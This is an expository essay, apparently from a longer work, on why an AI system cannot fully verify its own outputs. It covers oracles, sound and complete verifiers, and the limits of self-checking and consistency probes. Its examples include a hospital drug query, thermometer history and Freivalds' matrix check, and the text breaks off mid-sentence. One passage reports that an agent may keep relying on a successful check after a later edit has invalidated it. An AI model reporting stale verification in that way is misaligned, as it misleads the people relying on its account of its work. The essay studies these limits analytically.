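# Why an AI System Cannot Fully Check Its Own Correctness, and What an External Oracle Must Supply

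## What is being checked, by whom, and against what

Self-checking, in artificial intelligence, means that a system tests its own output before anyone relies on it. These systems are mostly built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text, including computer code. Such a model can reread its answer, score it, compare it with its other answers to the same question, and revise it. For some outputs this could in principle be enough. For example, whether 17 times 23 is 391 follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a system that has those rules has all the information it needs to check the answer. For many other outputs, correctness depends partly on information outside the system, which may lie with the person who asked, in the state of the world, or in what would happen after somebody acted on the answer. The argument that an AI system cannot fully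 check its own correctness concerns these outputs, and it also covers what an outside source, or oracle, would have to supply.

### A hospital asks about a drug

Hospital managers ask an AI assistant whether a certain drug shortens patients' stays. The assistant turns the question into a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, and runs it on the hospital's records. Patients who got the drug stayed fewer days, so the assistant recommends it. The query ran without an error message and the arithmetic is right, but the recommendation can still be wrong, for reasons largely unrelated to one another.

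Suppose the assistant counted each stay from the day of surgery, while the managers meant the day of admission. The count then leaves out three days for a patient who waits three days for surgery. If the drug goes mostly to patients with long waits, it will seem to shorten stays even if it has no effect on them. The assistant's output lacks *semantic correctness*, which means that an output means, or does, what the requester meant.

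Misreadings of this kind are a real risk in hospital data. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 21 healthcare professionals who queried a database of patient records in plain language, partly through a system that could ask them what they meant. The system asked for clarification on 40 of the 161 questions that the clinicians composed freely (24.8%), but on only one of the 56 that the researchers had spelled out in advance. Of the 42 resulting exchanges, 35.7% concerned which patients to include and 23.8% concerned how to define a measure, which is the problem with the hospital's "stay". These figures omit any question that the system misread without detecting any ambiguity.

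One remedy is to fill the gaps with defaults. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) examines clinical database questions, which leave open details such as time relations, population definitions and the order of events. It describes a method that settles these details by the conventions of health research, then shows the user the finished specification. The user can edit it, which is important because users at a particular hospital may not mean what researchers usually mean.

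Now suppose that the assistant counted the days as the managers wished, but that the drug does nothing and doctors had given it mainly to patients with milder illness, who would have gone home early anyway. The records accurately show shorter stays for patients given the drug, but this doesn't establish that the drug would shorten the next patient's stay. With the right mix of patients, the average stay could be shorter for those given the drug even if it lengthened every stay. The recommendation fails in *causal correctness*, which requires that an output's claims and assumptions about the effects of an action match what would happen if someone took the action.

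The remaining failures concern standards that the system did not set. A figure may be false because a clerk entered the wrong discharge dates, or because the assistant's summary gives four days where the query returned five. Or every figure may be true, but the hospital's goal was for patients to recover, not for stays to be short. Patients who leave early come back, so readmissions rise. *Objective correctness* requires both that claims fit the facts and that actions serve the intended goal. The term draws on two senses of "objective", which can mean independent of opinion or an aim.

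Unlike a misreading, which is a mismatch between the request and the output, the goal failure is a mismatch between the request and its purpose, so it remains even when the system reads the request perfectly. If the managers had written "from admission" into their question, they would have corrected the error about surgery but still had the readmissions. Causal claims are claims of fact in a broad sense, but they need a separate name because a flawless record of past treatment may not settle them.

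### Verification and validation

In software engineering, verification checks whether a product meets its specification, the statement of what it should do, and validation checks whether the specification captures what the customer needs. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010) reprints a question list drafted in the 1990s for NASA's independent verification and validation facility, which describes verification as building the system right and validation as building the right system. The author considers verification relatively objective, because precise documents should leave no room for judgement, and validation extremely subjective. The author also rejects the textbook habit of validating only at the start and end of a project, because requirements change during the work. In a reply to a reader, the author attributes most software-related accidents to a failure to validate,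 but gives no data.

If the specification reads "compare the mean number of days from surgery to discharge", the assistant's query passes verification. It fails validation for three reasons: the managers meant to count from a different day, a comparison of means does not show what the drug does, and short stays were not the aim. Whether an error counts as a failure of verification or of validation depends on the specification. If the managers had written "from admission", the same query would fail verification.

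*SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025), a benchmark for hospital databases, covers both tasks with 4,200 test cases for a checker that inspects a query before the database runs it. In some cases the question is clear but the query is wrong, and the checker should repair it. For example, a query meant to find how many people were admitted to the hospital counts admissions instead, so a patient admitted twice is counted twice. In other cases no query is right until the user says more, as when the user asks how many patients received a drug "in enough doses", and the checker should hand the question back. The benchmark classes a question about length of stay as clear and pairs it with a query that uses admission and discharge times. That is a sensible reading, but a surgeon interested in recovery after an operation might have wanted the stay counted differently.

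In traditional program verification, a person writes the specification and the verifier takes it as given. But in the preprint *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) points out that with language models, the same kind of model often produces both the reasoning and the specification. For example, an assistant that misreads "stay" as starting at surgery will write a test that counts from surgery, and the test will pass.

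Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that better tools do not remove the difficulty. Every machine check, from a second language model to a mathematical proof, compares a piece of work with a stated property, and no such comparison can show whether that property was the right one to state. Ghanem assigns that decision to whoever owns the requirement. He offers this as a design argument and does not assume that owners are infallible. The hospital's managers decide what to ask for, even though they may choose badly.

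### Verifiers, references and oracles

A *verifier* is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output. The *reference*, or ground truth, is what the verifier compares the output with, which may be an answer, a measurement, a specification or a person's judgement. Verifiers can make two kinds of error, and *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* borrows their names from decision theory. In a *miss*, the tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong. In a *false alarm*, the tester believes the program failed although it behaved properly.

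A verifier without misses is *sound*, and one without false alarms is *complete*. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the field, give the formal version. Let D(a) stand for "the verifier accepts behaviour a" and G(a) for "a is right according to the ground truth". Then

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a) for every a: whatever it accepts is right;
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a) for every a: whatever is right, it accepts.

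Either property alone is easy to achieve. A hospital that rejected all advice from its assistant would have a sound verifier, but the assistant would be useless. If the hospital accepted all advice instead, its verifier would be complete but would offer no protection from bad advice. Achieving both is difficult, and Barr and colleagues remark that test oracles in general cannot do it. They also stress that G is a conceptual device, since nobody knows it outside the most trivial cases.

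Yin uses "completeness" in a different sense, which causes confusion. He means the guarantee that no correct answer is missing from the list a system proposes. In one of his experiments, the true solutions to a problem were 0 and 2, but the system offered only 2, and a check by substitution passed it. Barr and colleagues would call that check unsound because it accepted a wrong answer to the request for all solutions.

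An *internal check* is any test of an output that uses only the system's weights (the numbers fixed by training), input, reasoning and random choices. Examples include rereading the output and taking a vote among several answers from the same model. An *oracle* is a source outside the system that returns a verdict or a reference value for an output.

The word "oracle" comes from two literatures that give it different powers. The mathematician Alan Turing introduced the ideal kind in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938). He imagined a machine that follows an ordinary table of moves until it reaches one special internal state, where it submits a formula to the oracle. The oracle decides whether the formula has a certain property, and the machine continues in one of two ways depending on the answer. Turing stipulated that the oracle never errs, and declined to describe it further, "apart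 from saying that it cannot be a machine". The oracle's range is still limited, because Turing proved that no machine with this oracle can decide, for every machine of the same type, whether that machine would go on printing the digits 0 and 1 for ever.

In software testing, an oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in the system under test. Barr and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's work of 1978. They define an oracle as a partial function, so it returns nothing on some inputs. *CoEvo* (2026), a system for training a model on multi-step causal reasoning, uses such an oracle. It applies coded rules and returns a pass, a violation or an abstention, and it is only as correct and complete as those rules.

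When no automatic procedure will work, a human must serve as the oracle. Barr and colleagues mention a philosophical position that human oracles are never wrong, because correctness is whatever the human judges it to be. This position has some appeal when the question is what the managers meant by "stay", but none when the question is what the drug does to patients. An oracle can therefore be wrong, unless it is ideal by definition.

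Even an accurate oracle may not identify the cause of a failure. *OOM-RL II* (2026) restricts the term "oracle" to evidence of realised outcomes, and notes that a financial loss does not identify a software fault. If the hospital adopts the drug and stays do not get shorter, the managers learn that they did not get the result they expected, but not whether the cause was the starting day, the mix of patients or the clerk's dates.

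Approvals have a similar limit. Yin distinguishes between records that a user authorised an action, references that establish a fact, and evidence that an action took effect. A manager's signature under the recommendation shows consent, and a pharmacy log shows that patients received the drug, but neither shows whether the drug shortened anyone's stay.

### Where the system ends

What counts as internal depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A language model alone has only its weights and the text of the request, so it can predict what a query would return but cannot run one. If it is connected to the hospital's database and to a code interpreter, a program that executes code, the system also holds the figure the query returns. It can then catch a summary that gives four days where the query returned five. The interpreter is outside the model but part of this larger system. Either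 boundary is correct, but it has to stay the same throughout an argument.

Tools such as program analysers and proof checkers do not share a language model's habits of error, so they supply an independent judgement on the properties they cover. Ghanem sees their limited coverage as their weakness. Yin makes the narrower point that recomputing a result with an interpreter certifies the computation but does not establish that the answer is right. For example, the interpreter may confirm that a query returns five days even though the query starts from the wrong day.

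A model with a laboratory has still more to check against. In the hospital, this would mean the system had authority to run a trial that gives the drug to patients chosen at random. The results would bear directly on the causal question, but they would not show what the managers meant by "stay", or whether they would accept more readmissions to free up beds. If the managers and the wards were also counted as parts of the system, the hospital would be checking itself. That is reasonable, but it is not an example of an AI system doing without outside help.

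The information a system holds can also go out of date. Alglave and Cousot (2026) warn in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* that an AI agent may keep a successful check in its working text after a later edit has invalidated the evidence. For example, an assistant might test its query, change one line and rely on the old result, which applies only to the earlier version.

### What "fully" claims

To check its own correctness fully, a system would need an internal check that accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one, in every sense of correctness that applies. According to the argument, no such check exists when correctness depends on something the system does not have.

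Internal checks can still work. They can be right every time on narrow questions, such as whether a query follows SQL grammar or uses only columns listed in the database description given to the model. On broader questions, a check that catches most misreadings is worth having. A verifier that errs once in a million cases and one that does no better than a coin toss both fall short of "fully", and we can only tell them apart by measuring their error rates.

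## The central argument: one inner state, two possible verdicts

Imagine two hospitals that use the same assistant and, by coincidence, hold identical records. The manager of each types the same question about the drug, but one means days from admission and the other means days from surgery. If the assistant makes the same random choices in both places, it writes the same query and reaches the same verdict when checking it. The query is right at only one hospital, so the verdict is wrong at one of them.

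The general argument has the same structure:

1. An internal check is a function V(s, y). Here y is the output and s is the system's state, meaning everything the system holds. V either accepts y or rejects it.
2. Whether the output is correct, C(y, w), depends on the world w, which includes the requester's intentions.
3. Some pair of possible worlds, w₁ and w₂, leaves the system in the same state s, but y is correct in w₁ and wrong in w₂.
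4. V therefore errs in one of these worlds. It returns the same verdict in both, so if it accepts y it errs in w₂, and if it rejects y it errs in w₁.

The first premise follows from the definition of an internal check. It applies whether a system rereads its answer, debates with copies of itself or reasons for a year, because these procedures all work on what is already in the system. Unlimited computing power would not help, which separates this argument from the undecidability theorems about the limits of computation. The second premise is hard to dispute for a request like the managers', since the same words can express different intentions.

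The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is not true of every output. For example, it fails for the answer to 17 times 23, which is 391 in every possible world. Anyone who uses the argument has to show that the premise holds for the kind of output in question.

The argument shows only that the check errs in one of two possible worlds, which need not be the actual one. An assistant that always counts from admission might never be used in a hospital where this is wrong. A designer can also choose which error to risk. A check that rejects y in state s may still be sound, and one that accepts y may still be complete, but no check can be both sound and complete across both worlds. A check that may also answer "undecided" can avoid both errors by leaving the question open.

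### From possible worlds to probabilities

The argument's relevance to AI depends on how far-fetched w₂ may be. If every conceivable world counts, the third premise holds for almost any factual claim, because somebody might have forged all the system's data. The argument would then be ordinary scepticism, with no special bearing on AI. Weighting worlds by their probability avoids this, because far-fetched worlds count for little.

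Let p be the probability that y is correct, given that the system is in state s. Suppose that nine in ten managers who type the question mean days from admission, and that nothing else could be wrong with the query. If the query counts from admission, p is 0.9. A check that accepts it errs with probability 1 − p, or 10%, and a check that rejects it errs with probability p, or 90%. A check that accepts at random, with probability a, errs with probability

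a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p.

This is a weighted average of 10% and 90%, so it cannot be lower than 10%. In general, any accept-or-reject check errs with probability at least min(p, 1 − p). When p is 0.5, no internal check does better than a coin toss. When p is 0.999, a check that accepts will err once in a thousand cases, which may be good enough.

The bound applies to each state separately, so it can't be calculated from a system's overall success rate alone. If a system gets 70% of its outputs right and p is 0.7 in every state, any internal check will err at least 30% of the time. But if p is 1 in 70% of the states and 0 in the rest, a perfect internal check is possible in principle.

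Instead of accepting or rejecting an output, the system can report a probability that it is right. These reports are *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the outputs to which it assigns 70% turn out to be right. The probability p is calibrated and is the most informative report the state supports, but calibration alone doesn't guarantee a report that informative. If 70% of a system's outputs are right, it can report 70% for every one and be calibrated, yet the reports won't help tell good outputs from bad, even when a perfect check exists. Establishing calibration also requires an outside reference, because the reports have to be compared with which outputs were right.

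### What self-approval is worth

When a system approves its own output, the user wants to know how much more to trust that output. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are right. A self-check passes 95% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones, while an independent check passes 95% of the right outputs and 10% of the wrong ones. These rates are invented for illustration.

| | Right outputs passed (of 700) | Wrong outputs passed (of 300) | Share of passed outputs that are right |
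|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 665 | 240 | 73.5% |
| Independent check | 665 | 30 | 95.7% |

Before any check, the user could be 70% confident in an output. The self-check's approval raises that confidence by only 3.5 percentage points, while the independent check's approval raises it by almost 26. Each check rejects 35 right outputs, so the whole difference comes from the wrong outputs they pass, which number 240 for the self-check and 30 for the independent check. A user who accepted everything would be wrong 300 times, compared with 275 times for one who followed the self-check and 65 times for one who followed the independent check.

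The self-check's rejections are more informative than its approvals, so it makes sense to take them seriously even if an approval means little. Of the 95 outputs it rejects, 60 are wrong, so a rejection raises the probability of an error from 30% to 63%.

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, gives a general bound. If a checker accepts at least a share 1 − ε of wrong outputs, its approval can multiply the odds of correctness by at most 1/(1 − ε). For a checker that accepts 80% of wrong outputs, the factor is at most 1.25, and the self-check in the table reaches 95/80, or about 1.19. For one that accepts 99%, the factor is at most about 1.01, so its approval is almost no evidence that an output is correct.

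By this arithmetic, an internal check that passed only 10% of wrong outputs would be just as valuable as an external check that did the same. Shared errors, such as a misreading of "stay" that recurs in the review, are a problem because they tend to raise the share of wrong outputs that pass.

Suppose the user runs the self-check ten times and it makes the same errors each time. The same 905 outputs pass every round, and 73.5% of them are still right. A user who mistook the ten approvals for independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.19 ten times and end up 93% confident.

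Real repetitions differ somewhat, because the model makes new random choices in each round. If one review misses a mistake by chance, the next may catch it, so several rounds can work better than one. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* gives an upper limit on this gain. Let Z stand for the blind spots that the producer and the checker share. If the critiques carry no information about correctness beyond what the output and Z carry, then any number of critiques together add no more information than Z would. The preprint also claims that many such critiques provide no more information than one. This does not follow, because one noisy critique may provide much less information than the limit allows, and further critiques may supply the rest.

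The preprint recommends showing the output to a fresh copy of the same model, without the reasoning that produced it. It calls this external selection, but the check is still internal because the fresh copy uses only information the system already has. The fresh copy has less information than the original and cannot lower the bound min(p, 1 − p), though it may come closer to the bound if the original's reasoning was misleading. The preprint acknowledges that errors caused by the shared weights remain.

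### Why coherence does not single out truth

Perhaps a system can do better by looking for answers that are consistent with each other. Truths never contradict each other, so a consistent set of answers might be a true one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method based on this idea, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS looks for the truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

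For each yes-or-no question, the researchers make a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). They then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations for a text and returns a number p(x) between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. The training uses no correct answers. It only minimises the sum of two penalties:

- [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one;
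- min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}², which is zero when one of them is zero, and so discourages a probe from answering 50% to everything.

Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model other than truth would satisfy such conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies them perfectly. For example, a probe could output p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and p(x⁺) = 0 and p(x⁻) = 1 when it has an odd number. The two outputs add up to one, so the consistency penalty is zero. One of them is always zero, so the other penalty is zero too. The probe's output depends only on whether the number of letters is even, but it scores as well as a probe whose output matches the truth.

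A second theorem extends this to probes that return values between 0 and 1. Any probe can be altered to match any labelling of the questions. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the label, each of its two probabilities is replaced by one minus that probability. Under a version of the penalties that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, the altered probe scores exactly the same as the original.

These theorems show that arbitrary solutions exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple probe could compute them from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt. The probes, which had previously distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, now did no better than chance at this, and many of the CCS probes detected the added word with 100% accuracy. When the researchers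 instead inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a fictional reviewer called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's. The researchers caution that such a probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text.

A less artificial test involved identifying the topics of short texts. The prompt said that Alice answers correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies, though they did well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answers. The failure is therefore not inevitable, but probes that differed only in their random starting values gave different answers about companies.

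The models in these experiments are old, but the proof does not depend on them. The experiments also go beyond the four-step argument by showing that the activations did contain the information about the reviews, since a probe trained on correct answers worked well throughout. Training with these outside labels picked out that information where searching for consistency had failed. CCS also needs a little outside help. A probe and its mirror image satisfy the conditions equally well, so the researchers compare the probe's answers with known ones to find out which side means "true".

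Farquhar and colleagues expect that further consistency conditions would exclude bananas and sheds, but speculate that they would not exclude the beliefs of other people. Those beliefs can be thoroughly consistent and still mistaken, and a language model has good reason to represent them because it has to predict what those people write.

### Newspapers, goldfinches and a gas gauge

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since honest and dishonest men would both say yes. His answer therefore doesn't change the odds that he is honest.

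Ludwig Wittgenstein considered someone who checks a memory against a mental image of a timetable. He objected that "justification consists in appealing to something independent" (quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*), and compared the procedure to buying several copies of a newspaper to confirm what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* interprets him as asking whether a speaker with a purely private language has anything to remember apart from the impression of remembering it, and warns against reading this as a point about unreliable memory. An AI system's situation is usually less extreme, because there is a fact about what the managers meant or what the drug does.

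A second copy of a newspaper can reveal a smudge or a missing page in the first, but not a false story, because every copy carries the same story. Similarly, if several answers sampled from one model disagree, at least one of them contains an error, but an error that comes from the weights may appear in all of them.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how we could show that sense perception is reliable. We might collect many perceptual beliefs, find that 97% are true, and conclude that the senses are reliable. But to check your belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I have to look out of the window. A camera doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to look at the photographs. The argument is *epistemically circular*, because anyone who accepts its premises is already relying on the senses in practice. It is not circular in the ordinary logical sense,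 because the conclusion that the senses are reliable is not among the premises.

Alston allows that such arguments may still have some value. Perhaps a belief about a goldfinch is justified simply because it arises from experience in the normal way and there is no reason to doubt it. Then the premises are justified without prior proof that the senses are reliable, and they can justify the conclusion. But the argument cannot persuade anyone who truly distrusts the senses. In a later book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he adds that a crystal-ball gazer could defend the crystal ball in the same way, so the method does not help us separate trustworthy sources from others.

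Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000 illustrates the weakness. Roxanne has never tested her car's gas gauge, but she believes whatever it indicates. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, or that it reads "half" and the tank is half full. After many such observations she concludes that the gauge is reliable, since it has never been wrong, but her record would be just as perfect if the gauge had been stuck on "full" the whole time. Vogel calls her reasoning *bootstrapping*.

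Vogel used the case against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge is reliable, every step of Roxanne's reasoning is reliable too, so she would count as knowing her conclusion. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. Such theories make it too easy to know that our sources are reliable. But if we must first know that a source is reliable, we need another source to establish that, and we soon run out of sources or reason in a circle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no fully satisfactory solution.

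The argument about internal checks concerns how often a check errs, not whether someone is justified in relying on it, so it does not depend on how this dispute ends. Even if Roxanne can know that her gauge is reliable, her method would lead her to approve a broken gauge as readily as a good one. The kind of error matters more here. Alvin Goldman suggested that the relevant alternative to reliable eyesight is eyesight that errs at random. Such eyes would give us many inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, our eyes might instead err systematically, and we would go on believing they were reliable. Likewise, a system that compares its own answers has some chance of finding random errors but much less of finding systematic ones.

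### Thermometers without a trusted thermometer

The argument may seem to prove too much, because people cannot check their beliefs from outside their own minds either. We check memories against other memories and instruments against other instruments, and we have still learned a great deal. *Inventing temperature measurement and scientific progress* (Chang, 2004) examines the case of the first thermometer makers, who had no trusted thermometer to compare theirs with.

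Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 degrees, which were defined by the freezing and boiling of water, but disagreed in between. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26, according to figures from Chang's *Inventing Temperature* reproduced in NYU lecture notes on the book. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, we would already have to know the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We infer a quantity we cannot observe from one we can, using a law that connects them, but we cannot test the law without knowing the unobserved quantity.

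In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to get round the problem by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. When the calculated temperature was 40, the midpoint of his 80-degree scale, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, closer than any of the others, and the water thermometer read 19.2. His calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption, so the experiment could not settle which thermometer was right.

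In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, a standard known as *comparability*. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass showed 360.5 and 354. Two air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, so Regnault chose the air thermometer for high temperatures.

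His test shows that coherence can eliminate a candidate without any assumption about which readings are true, except that a body has only one temperature at a time. But as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out, the test did not prove that the air thermometer was correct. According to NYU's notes, several types of thermometer might have passed and still disagreed with each other. Comparability would then have left two candidate temperatures for the same flame, like the two worlds in the third premise.

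So people cannot fully check their beliefs from the inside either, which is consistent with the argument. However, Regnault's thermometers were in contact with something hot, and the heat could make them disagree. When a model compares ten of its own answers, it gets no new evidence from the things those answers are about.

### An oracle inside the system

The four steps still hold if we count the model and its thermometers as one system. One could object that this system contains its own oracle and can check itself, which is true. But its state s now includes the readings, so fewer pairs of worlds leave it in the same state, and the argument applies to any pairs that remain.

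Roxanne's gauge is already part of her car. If a mechanic adds a second sensor, the car can detect that one of the two has stuck, but not a fault that affects both, such as a wrong figure for the size of the tank. No number of sensors in the tank can show whether Roxanne means to drive back as well when she asks for "enough fuel for the trip".

The car's computer could ask her. Her answer would then become part of the computer's state, and a check that uses it can succeed where an earlier check could only be a guess.

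### Whether enough evidence leaves only one world

The third premise can be attacked more directly. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, and its input may include a long conversation and many documents. A wrong answer may fit some of this evidence, but is much less likely to fit all of it. In a crossword, several words may fit one clue, but usually only one also fits the crossing words. With enough varied evidence, p may be so close to 1 that the bound on errors hardly matters.

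This objection is correct for many outputs. Suppose the assistant has the hospital's last ten annual reports, and each counts a stay from admission. If the reports are independent, and each is twice as probable when the managers mean admission as when they mean surgery, together they multiply the odds in favour of admission by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The managers might still mean surgery, but the assistant could reasonably ignore that possibility.

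The calculation works only if each piece of evidence is more probable in one world than in the other. Ten thousand more patient records would not show what the managers mean, because the records would be the same in both worlds. The pieces must also be independent. If someone copied the definition from the first report into the other nine, all ten together multiply the odds by 2 instead of 1,024. The assistant may not be able to tell from the reports whether anyone copied the definition.

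Conflicting evidence raises another problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that when an experiment contradicts a prediction, we learn that something in a group of assumptions is wrong, but not which one. Suppose the database contains a note that stays start at surgery. The assistant can detect that the note conflicts with the reports, but it could resolve the conflict by dismissing the note as outdated or by deciding that the managers changed their definition. It would need to know when someone wrote the note, or ask the managers.

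## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

A completed Sudoku is easy to check. Every row, column and box must contain each number once, and the printed clues must be unchanged, so anyone with the puzzle can judge a solution without looking anything up. Finding the solution can take much longer. Puzzles like this motivate the common claim in AI research that verification is easier than generation, which gives some hope that a system could catch mistakes it can't avoid making. But the claim holds only if the problem statement determines which answers are right, there is a quick procedure for testing them, and the system carries out that procedure without mistakes.

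### Problems with solutions that are easy to check

Computer scientists put such problems in a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP if we allow grids of any size, and the completed grid is the evidence. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but most experts believe they are, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

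Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that checking is easier in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The definition also guarantees easy checking only when a solution exists. If a system reports that a huge Sudoku has no solution, there is no completed grid to inspect, and nobody knows of another kind of short evidence that would always exist.

Whether the problem statement fixes the answer is a separate matter from how long checking takes. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, measures it by the ratio

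R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone reads the input X, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. The ratio I(X;Y)/H(Y) is 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification. When it is lower, no model of any size can exceed it. Majumdar calls tasks with a ratio of 1 "fully verifiable", but the ratio measures only information, not the work needed to use it. For example, the text of a computer program determines whether the program will ever stop, but no method can work this out for every program.

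### Checking a product without multiplying again

Rūsiņš Freivalds discovered a particularly simple quick check in the 1970s. Suppose a system multiplies two matrices, A and B, which are square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns, and reports the product C. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications, so doing it again would be an expensive way to check. Freivalds' check is cheaper:

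1. Toss a coin n times to get a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two final columns are equal, and reject it otherwise.

Each multiplication here is of a table by a single column, so it takes only about n² steps. If C is right, the columns A(Br) and Cr are always equal, because A(Br) = (AB)r. If C is wrong, the table of differences D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The check misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the one in row i. Once every coin except the j-th has been flipped, changing r's j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the row i entry of Dr by d, so at most one of the two values can make that entry zero. A round therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds with new coin flips all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which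 is less than one in a million.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), the true product gives (22, 50) and the reported one gives (22, 51), so the check catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both give (19, 43) and the check misses it.

For tables with 1,000 rows, 20 rounds of checking take about 60 million steps, compared with a billion for multiplying the tables again by the schoolbook method. For tables with fewer than 60 rows, 20 rounds take more steps than multiplying again.

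A system can run this check on its own output without outside help. Its state already contains A, B and C, which together determine whether C is right, so the two worlds in the central argument cannot arise. The check always accepts a correct C, and the user can make the chance of accepting a wrong one as small as they like. That chance comes only from the coin flips, so the guarantee covers every wrong C, even one designed to pass, provided its designer could not predict the flips.

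The proof assumes that the system does the arithmetic correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly, which a language model working through sums in writing may not do. Suppose the model makes a mistake in one round in ten, and always accepts C when it does. If these mistakes are independent, each round misses an error in C with probability at most 0.55, and the chance that 20 rounds all miss it is at most about 1 in 156,000. But if the model makes the same mistake in every round, and made it when it produced C, further rounds may add nothing. It is safer for the model to run the check as code.

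### Programs and models that prove their answers

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of *program checking*. A checker receives an input x and a program P that may be faulty, and it can run P on x and on other inputs. With high probability, it must approve if P is right on every input and report a fault if P's answer on x is wrong. P may therefore be wrong on other inputs even when the checker approves its answer on x. The checker's own work must also take less time than P's, since otherwise it could solve the problem again.

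One of their checkers is for a problem about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Proving that two graphs are not isomorphic seems to require ruling out every relabelling. A graph with 1,000 points has 1000! relabellings (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on), and *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* notes that nobody could write such a proof down.

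The checker gets around this by running the program on more inputs. Suppose P outputs that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels, and runs P to test whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G. If P's original output was right, a correct program will answer "yes" whenever the checker picked G and "no" whenever it picked H. If the output was wrong, shuffled copies of G and H are indistinguishable, so P's answer matches the checker's pick only half the time. The chance that a wrong output passes 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

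This method uses the central argument. P receives the same input in two different situations, so its chance of answering correctly is no better than one half. The method fails if P can see the result of the coin toss. For example, a language model that picked the graph and then answered the question in the same text would already have the right answer in its context.

In an *interactive proof*, the untrusted program becomes a prover with unlimited computing power, which may give whatever replies are most likely to deceive the verifier. The verifier is fast and can toss coins. *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* requires that some prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 3/4, and that no prover can convince it of a false one with probability above 1/4. Repeating the proof shrinks both error probabilities. According to *Proof-of-work certificates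 that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018), interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The verifier can do even more with two provers that cannot communicate, because it can check one's replies against the other's. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that a polynomial-time verifier can then check exponentially long computations.

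Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply the idea to machine learning. They imagine Bob, a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but that is an average and does not tell him whether this answer is right. A *self-proving* model would go on to prove its answer to a fixed verifier V, which asks it questions and then accepts or rejects. Two different kinds of guarantee apply:

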